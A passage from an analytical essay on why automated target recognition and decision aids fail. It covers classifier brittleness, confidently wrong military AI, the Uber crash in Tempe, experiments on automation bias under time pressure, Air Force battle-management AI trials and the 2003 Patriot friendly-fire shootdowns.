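The classifiers performed fairly well when the radar itself changed, but not when the vehicle's surroundings or the viewing direction changed. SARATR-X, which did best when training and test conditions matched, scored only 2.7 per cent in woodland after training on open ground. Random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5 per cent.

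These figures make recognition look worse than it would be for some military purposes, since many of the errors may come from mistaking one small car for another. In other respects the test was easy, because the researchers kept the vehicles apart and flew without rain, mostly at night in light winds. They also point out that classifiers score nearly 99 per cent on an American data set from the 1990s, which more than half of the studies in this field still use. That data set shows ten types of vehicle on grass, so high scores on it are a poor guide to performance in a town.

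Newer software may do better, but its developers have mostly tested it on other problems. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) covers twelve benchmarks and examines resistance to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images. The paper acknowledges that it does not establish robustness to changes of sensor, resolution or geometry.

Detection accuracy on infrared images shows a similar drop with distance. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on infrared images from a US Army collection, which showed four types of vehicle in a desert at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres, by day and by night. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, was 99.6 per cent at the training distances and 37.7 per cent at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, the score was 62.2 per cent for a Russian-designed T-72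 tank and 16.3 per cent for a pickup truck, and about 30 per cent of the detector's T-72 reports were wrong.

The score at familiar distances is probably too high. The images are frames from one-minute videos, so many test frames may be almost identical to frames the detector had trained on. The result at 3 kilometres avoids this problem, but it comes from a modified version of a detector that was already several years old. It is good evidence that a difference of half a kilometre can greatly affect detection, but it is weaker evidence about the best current systems.

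Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, adapted a detector to infrared surveillance images of pedestrians, then added 14 simulated disturbances to the images, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at the highest of five severity levels. Average precision fell from about 94 to a mean of 56. It was 80 with defocus blur, 13 with simulated snow and zero with reduced contrast. Real snow affects a heat camera differently from a filter applied to a finished image, so the figures do not predict performance in any particular weather.

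Much of this loss was avoidable. The detector was first trained on ordinary colour photographs, and adapting it to infrared made it less robust. Medeiros and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and adapted versions, which raised the mean score to 75 without slowing the detector. With reduced contrast, however, the averaged version still scored only about 11. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on artificial aerial images, which improved detection in unfamiliar regions by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training on the original region alone. Both methods help before deployment, when engineers have some idea of what will change.

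*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests detectors on new military images that include partly hidden and small objects. To compare software trained on civilian data, it puts cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class. A detector could therefore get every vehicle right without being able to tell a bus from a tank, which is the distinction that matters most in combat. All these tests compare programs only with one another, so they do not show whether a trained analyst would do better with the same pictures.

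### The Air Force's overconfident algorithm

The best-known military example of confident error comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, who in 2021 described a trial of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time but was 90 per cent confident, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

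If the program's average confidence score was 90 per cent, about 10 in every 100 labels should have been wrong, but about 75 were. Simpson was speaking from memory, however, and the article gives no sample size, data set or definition of confidence. The trial changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it can't show which change caused the errors. The angle alone could have caused many of them. In the radar test by Liu and colleagues, the best classifier trained at 15 degrees below the horizontal scored 63 per cent at 30 degrees and 21 per cent at 60.

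Later accounts have changed details of the story. Military Times wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Defense One describes an experiment with changed inputs. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the surface-to-surface missile as surface-to-air. The episode supports the claim that high scores can accompany frequent errors, but it doesn't provide an error rate for military AI, then or now.

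### How recognition errors make a control system erratic

A self-regulating system keeps acting on its labels, so one misread picture can lead to further errors. It senses an object, labels it, predicts its movement, chooses an action and senses again. If each new label restarts part of this cycle, small amounts of noise can keep the system from ever completing it.

An object's label may change from one frame to the next if its score is close to the threshold. At ten frames per second, software that waits for five identical labels in a row before it predicts a path needs half a second if the label is steady. If each frame is equally likely to give either of two labels, the average wait is 31 frames, or just over three seconds. This delay can occur even if the object is visible the whole time and the software records every position correctly.

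Swapped tracks cause the opposite problem, because the system keeps evidence that belongs to another object. In the example of airliners and missiles, 22 readings of a missile bring the log-odds to about 11. If the missile crosses paths with an airliner and the software swaps their tracks, it assigns that total to the airliner. Each new reading of the airliner lowers the total by only 0.5 on average, so the log-odds take about 22 more readings to return to zero.

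Erasing an object's history every time its label changes would limit the damage from a swap, but it would also discard the object's past positions, which show where it is heading whether it is a car or a bicycle.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental self-driving system and employed an operator to supervise it. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

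The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). After that, the system based its labels on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
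| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a path. It gave an object labelled "other" no destination and treated it as stationary. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. A line through her successive positions would have shown her walking towards the car's lane, whatever her label.

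When the software finally recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second rule delayed its response. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the collision was still unavoidable under the braking limit, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

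The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause raised the impact speed. If the brakes had reached the permitted maximum immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the speed would have been between about 31 and 35 miles per hour. Removing the pause alone would have made only a modest difference, because the repeated relabelling had already taken more than four seconds.

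An attentive driver could have done better than the machine. The operator's view was clear, and the NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The design relied on her to correct the machine's errors, but she had rarely had to act in months of work. The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a usually reliable machine less closely.

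### Testing the remedies

A well-calibrated score would show when a classification is uncertain. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that needs little computation, divides the log-odds by a number that engineers choose using data the classifier has not trained on. Dividing by two would turn a reported probability of 99 per cent into about 91 per cent. With two possible labels, this never changes which one has the higher score, so it can correct the confidence but not a wrong label. The correction also depends on the data used to choose the number, which may not resemble data from the battlefield.

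*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) compares confidence with accuracy at different noise levels. The average gap was 4 percentage points in mild noise and 24 points in the heaviest. A correction that adjusted selected parts of the output reduced the gap in the heaviest noise to 13 points, but widened it from 4 points to 8 at one moderate noise level. Target recognition may respond differently, but designers should still test calibration at each level of degradation, because an overall average could hide the range in which a correction makes calibration worse.

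A system that can abstain uses the score to decide when to withhold a label. The designer sets a threshold for how sure the system must be, then measures its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those answers. *ELC* (2026) applies this method to radar pulses, which can help identify the equipment that sent them, and varies the threshold to show how accuracy changes with coverage. In the example of airliners and missiles, a system that must be at least 90 per cent sure after three readings labels 36 per cent of objects and leaves the rest to someone else. Its error rate on the objects it labels is 4.6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if it had to label everything.

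*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that ordinary abstention, which rejects inputs with low confidence scores, screens out likely errors only if the model is well calibrated. The Air Force program, with its reported confidence of 90 per cent, might have answered on nearly every input. An alternative is to train a separate selector to reject inputs on which it predicts that the model's confidence and accuracy will differ. But the selector also learns from past data, so an unfamiliar kind of deception could mislead it too.

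Delayed switching reduces flicker in labels. If a camera produces ten frames per second and each frame has an independent 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, the label changes almost twice a second. Requiring three contrary frames in a row before a switch reduces false switches to about one every two minutes. It delays a correct switch by about a quarter of a second, which is short even in a 7-second window. But a patch of haze that lasts a second can produce ten wrong frames in a row, which would still cause a false switch.

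After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But engineers can easily prepare for a crash whose details they already know, and because the simulation tested all the changes together, it cannot show how much keeping past positions contributed. Uber also reported that hard braking in response to false alarms did not increase, which suggests that the pause had done little to improve safety.

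The strongest test results are for a simple backup controller, which watches for one danger and responds with one action. Uber's Volvo came from the factory with such a system, which could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber had switched it off during self-driving because its radar and the self-driving system's radar might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

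Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement for the NTSB. The factory system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided a collision in 17 of the 20, because the slower car would have given her time to walk past. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided more independent evidence by recreating the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy. The same model of car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

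The backup had less information about the road than Uber's software, and it started braking after that software had first detected the woman. It did better in these tests because it braked once she was on a collision path, without having to work out where she intended to go.

### When holding fire is dangerous

Braking is usually a safe response to uncertainty on a city street, but a ship under attack has no equivalent. If a system abstains until the time to decide runs out, the result is the same as holding fire, unless its designers have made it fire by default.

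In the earlier figures, out of 100 objects, half of them missiles, the cautious system leaves 64 undecided after three readings. If time runs out and it holds fire on all 64, it lets 32 missiles through. If it instead fired at every undecided object that looked more like a missile than an airliner, it would let about 9 missiles through and shoot down about 9 airliners. So holding fire spares about 9 airliners but lets through about 23 more missiles. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each mistake does, which is the same judgment that sets the firing threshold. If most of the objects were friendly aircraft, the case for holding fire would be stronger.

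Handing the undecided cases to a person helps if the person has time and another source of evidence. A handover after three one-second readings leaves four seconds of the 7-second window. With only those three readings, even a perfect judge would misjudge about 28 per cent of these cases. A radio reply or a picture from another ship could reduce that error, but only if it arrived within the four seconds.

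Commanders can make waiting safer by risking a machine instead of a crew, which the analyst Larry Lewis calls "tactical patience". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes his proposal to send an uncrewed aircraft closer to identify a suspected threat, accepting that the aircraft might be shot down. Holding fire then risks only that loss, so the threshold for firing can be much higher. If an attack drone can't identify its target confidently, a simple backup rule can also make it break off and climb away. Neither arrangement helps a crewed ship when the unidentified object is already close, because the ship can't break off the encounter.

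## Experiments on people who decide under time limits with machine advice

A system that hands an unclear case to a person will often show its own best guess. The person may then accept a wrong guess (automation bias) or reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). A human in the loop adds little protection if people often make these mistakes, or if a deadline makes them more common.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds or less

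Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first completed five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

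Ten trials followed, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In the first five, the features were only partly visible in the picture, but participants could still work out the answer. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden.

On most trials, a supposed team member offered an identification after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then keep or change that answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. On about one trial in nine, no advice came and the first answer was final.

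Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice, and did so about 3 percentage points more often on the harder trials. After advice from the AI, those who had failed every practice round changed more than 25 per cent of their answers, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure openness to advice, not automation bias. Many participants also had little skill at the task, and so little to lose by taking advice. On average they got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 50.

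In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for these civilians.

The main comparison covers the easier trials with advice from the AI, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

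| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice those in the second row because it covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice. The second row's 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. Without those trials, the rates would be about 7.8 and 18 per cent before adjustment. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent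 confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Advice that is right on a random half of trials contradicts the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant is. The selection should therefore have left about 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the civilians, but the totals in the table are twice as large and match the number of all easier trials with AI advice.

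The 44 and 45 per cent therefore almost certainly include people who answered correctly, were told so and kept their answer. These figures don't show how often participants refused a correction, so they can't support the paper's conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often holds despite this problem. Civilians probably gave more wrong first answers, which bad advice could not make worse, so the real difference may be larger than the one in the table.

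### How far the results apply to real crews

The cadets were future officers, not experienced operators. The course director invited 529 of them, and 236 took part for a little course credit. Nobody was in danger, though danger would not necessarily have made them more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on decisions with AI advice, people with more at stake thought for longer. They also followed wrong advice more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

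The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of a participant's first answer, but their willingness to change it may well depend on what they think of AI.

The experiment also could not test whether participants would overlook a threat because a machine gave no alert, since they always identified the aircraft before hearing from the adviser. This form of automation bias matters most for a weapon with a human on the loop, whose supervisor may see no reason to intervene.

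The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would accept. This may have made participants seem more resistant to bad advice than real crews are. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator whose system has been right a thousand times has good reason to trust it and will probably trust it the next time too, and Patriot crews in 2003 were in a similar position.

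Finally, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the time limits. The researchers changed the limit and the hidden features together, and the harder trials always came last. Participants changed their answers more often on those trials, but the cause could be the shorter time, the missing feature or tiredness. The limits also applied only to the first identification, as far as the researchers describe, while a crew under attack has to weigh the machine's advice before the deadline too.

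### Does less time make people follow machines more?

Horowitz and Kahn treat the effect of time pressure on automation bias as already established, so they did not form a hypothesis about it. They cite, among other earlier work, Mary Cummings's 2004 conference paper *Automation bias in intelligent time critical decision support systems*. It is a reasonable citation for the claim that automation bias matters when time is short, but showing that short time causes the bias requires an experiment in which people do the same task with more and with less time.

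Such an experiment also has to record responses to right and wrong advice separately, because relying more on a machine can be sensible. Suppose a hurried person working alone would identify 75 per cent of objects correctly. Always following an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise that to 95 per cent, while always following one that is right 60 per cent of the time would lower it to 60 per cent. The person follows all of the wrong advice in both cases, but is worse off only with the less accurate aid.

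*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that participants in a simulated drone search for targets depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller. Given enough time, their participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure reduced this algorithm aversion, and participants tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better.

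Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage, some alone and others with an aid of high or low reliability. Each person had 9 seconds per image in some trials and 4.5 seconds in others, limits close to the 7-second window against the fast missile. Time pressure made decisions worse. An aid could reduce this effect, but only if its advice came after people had made their own assessment. Person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

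A team can do worse than its machine alone because people overrule the machine in the wrong cases. If an aid chooses correctly between two labels 95 per cent of the time and a person reverses one answer in ten at random, accuracy falls to 86 per cent. Overruling improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. Few people could meet that standard on familiar images. The standard is easier to meet in conditions where the machine performs poorly, as with the Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time, but the person first has to notice that the conditions have changed.

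The timing of advice also mattered in an experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2023). Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before making a decision, others only afterwards, and a third group received a mixture of the two. When the advice came first, people under time pressure relied on it too much and answered faster. This difference did not appear without time pressure. The researchers call their results mixed.

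*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, uses the same experiment to argue for showing advice first when time is short, because people answered faster with similar accuracy. Rieger and Manzey's results favour showing it second. Showing advice first saves seconds, which matters a lot if the aid is usually right and a late answer is useless. It is more important for the person to look independently first if the aid may be wrong in a way they could detect.

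In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on examining tissue samples, time pressure slightly increased reliance on AI. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore the AI's estimate and 1 if they adopt it completely. Among 28 participants, the mean rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. For someone whose own estimate is 40 when the AI's is 60, that would move the final answer from about 49.6 to 50.8. The measure does not separate good advice from bad, so the increase does not by itself show more automation bias.

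Other evidence conflicts with the common claim. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's. Perhaps hurried people settle for whichever answer they have first, which is the machine's if they see it before deciding and their own if they have already decided. This would fit both that study and the one by Swaroop and colleagues. It does not explain the small increase in the tissue experiment, which was measured by comparing people's final answers with estimates they made without help.

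In *Raising the Stakes*, participants who deliberated longer rejected wrong advice more often, but they also rejected more correct advice. But they chose how long to think, so harder cases may have caused both the longer deliberation and the errors.

These experiments suggest that time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine, especially if its advice arrives before they have formed a view. Whether they then make more mistakes depends on how good the machine is. None of the experiments tested military crews defending themselves. Most gave people a single image or question at a time, while an air-defence crew may face several tracks at once.

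### The Air Force's trials of machine-generated plans

The US Air Force has tested machine advice on military staff in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software suggests options to the participants, battle managers who direct aircraft and weapons. Most of their decisions take minutes, and a plan can be flawed in more ways than a label given to an aircraft can. Software teams had only a week or two to build their tools for the first two rounds.

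| Round | What the software did | Speed | Quality of its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Proposed possible and permitted actions against a target | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid proposals; errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Accuracy "on par" with people's; one case of 70% validity |
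| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planned whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Combined all three tasks | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one participant's account | No share of valid plans in the published accounts |

In the first round, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article for the Air Force's public affairs office. Practice on the first scenario may account for part of the gain, though practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster.

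In the second round, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the department says that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid.

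Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. But he said not all of the software's plans were workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

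The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an enthusiastic official press release from a few days earlier. The two accounts are compatible if the people's plans were also poor, since "on par" means only that the plans were of equal quality.

Checking would also remove most of the speedup. The software is 400 times faster per plan by the figures Claude gave, but a battle manager gets that full gain only by approving plans without reading them. If checking each plan for subtle errors takes one minute, the total time per plan falls from 5.3 minutes to about one, a fivefold gain.

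### How strong is the 97 per cent result?

Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part in the third round, along with seven software teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The software was also up to 90 per cent faster.

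The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

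People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapon statistics. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Software has an advantage here, but only if someone prepares the data in advance, which may be impossible when the situation is new.

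Another weakness of the test was that the simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. The kind of mistake Claude had described, a sensor unsuited to the weather, may therefore have had little effect on the software's score.

Henley's articles also do not explain what made a plan "valid", who scored the plans, or whether the scorers knew which ones came from software. A plan could count as valid because it broke no rule, because an expert thought it would work, or because it succeeded in a simulation, and these standards could produce very different percentages. The low figure for people, 48 per cent, suggests that either the scenario was hard or the standard was strict.

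The follow-up, MASH, linked tools from different companies so that the output of one became the input of the next, which meant an error at one step could carry through to the complete plan. If each of three steps were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 73 per cent of plans would be free of errors. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes battle managers testing the software's logic with the developers sitting behind them. This is useful for improving a product but is not an independent evaluation. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

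The trials show that software can give military staff many more options. They offer little evidence on automation bias, because the published results do not include how often battle managers accepted an invalid plan. One participant in the third round, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. Her trust may have been justified, but checking for automation bias would require measuring whether she and her colleagues still noticed the shortcomings that remained in the plans.

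### What training changes

The cadets' results suggest that training can make people harder to mislead, but they do not prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. Cadets may differ from other students because the academy selects them, because they expect to command soldiers, or because they tried harder on a survey sent by their course director. Once the regression controlled for West Point attendance, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. A short course on how AI works might therefore not reproduce the difference.

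Some knowledge of AI may increase reliance at first. In the nine-country experiment, the estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent for participants with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People with more background also tended to use the advice better. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge and experience of AI increased. These are differences between people, so they don't show that teaching people with little background would make them respond like those with more.

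Experience with the task has had conflicting effects. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, and an earlier study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not reported. Experience may help people recognise bad advice but also teach them to stop looking when no alarm sounds. Training that only presents operators with wrong recommendations would not prepare them for problems the automation fails to report.

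Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with better design and procedures. Their evidence comes from case studies of Tesla cars, airliners, and army and navy air defences. Case studies can show how automation bias contributes to an accident, but they cannot measure how much a new training course or display would reduce that bias.

### What displays change

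Telling people how well an adviser has been tested can change how they use its advice. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told that the adviser had completed extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Comparable civilians changed nearly the same share in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers chose at random whether its advice was right or wrong. Trained users may therefore be more vulnerable than untrained ones to a false claim of reliability, such as a test score from conditions unlike those in which they are fighting.

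Explanations don't necessarily help people detect errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares AI predictions with and without written explanations from a language model. People relied on the predictions more when they came with explanations, and much of that added reliance was on wrong predictions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, which would be a serious drawback when time is short.

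A display can instead show the evidence behind a recommendation, such as the missing IFF reply and the measured height, without adding an argument for a conclusion. Tatasciore and Loft note in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* that such transparency can help people use an aid more accurately, and examined how far it offsets time pressure for people managing uncrewed vehicles. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users check a machine's output for themselves. They warn that explanations that are too simple, or take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust.

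The simplest design with experimental support withholds the machine's advice until the person has made an assessment. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage test, the aid helped under time pressure in the version that worked this way. On a warship, the operator could record "probably an airliner" before the software displayed its own label, and a disagreement would prompt a second IFF query or a radio call. A 7-second window is probably too short for that sequence, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether the operator spends it examining the track or reading the machine's advice.

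## Accidents in which automated weapons misread their targets

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews had to choose in combat between examining a track and trusting the system's label. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Both times, the system displayed an incoming missile where there was only a friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, reports that American Patriot units made nine other engagements in that war, all against real Iraqi missiles. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, therefore hit friendly aircraft.

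The batteries were there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets that follow a high arc. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The system labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the crews were allowed to fire on both types of missile.

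### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when the Patriot missile struck. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and American witnesses.

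The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have protected the Tornado, but the system might then have missed an anti-radiation missile of a type Iraq was not known to have.

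The crew queried the aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and got no answer. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the set had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed to follow it.

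Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery could not check because it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes, but it would have helped if only Mode 4 had failed.

The battery may have lacked the codes partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They made their decision using one radar and knew little about what other units could see. The board thought that with a wider picture, they would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with broken IFF.

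The summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile, with about one minute to decide. This fits Kahn and colleagues' statement, in their study of automation bias, that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Tornado was therefore probably shot down with a human in the loop. The crew had time to call headquarters through the relay, and perhaps time to wait. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

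Waiting would have seemed dangerous to a crew who thought the missile was aimed at them. Their training also discouraged waiting. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

American investigators gave more weight to the aircraft's role in the accident. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, and that the failed IFF had caused the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army used it. If the IFF fault were the whole explanation, a better cockpit warning would be enough,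 but the British list implies that the next aircraft with a silent transponder would also have been in danger.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017).

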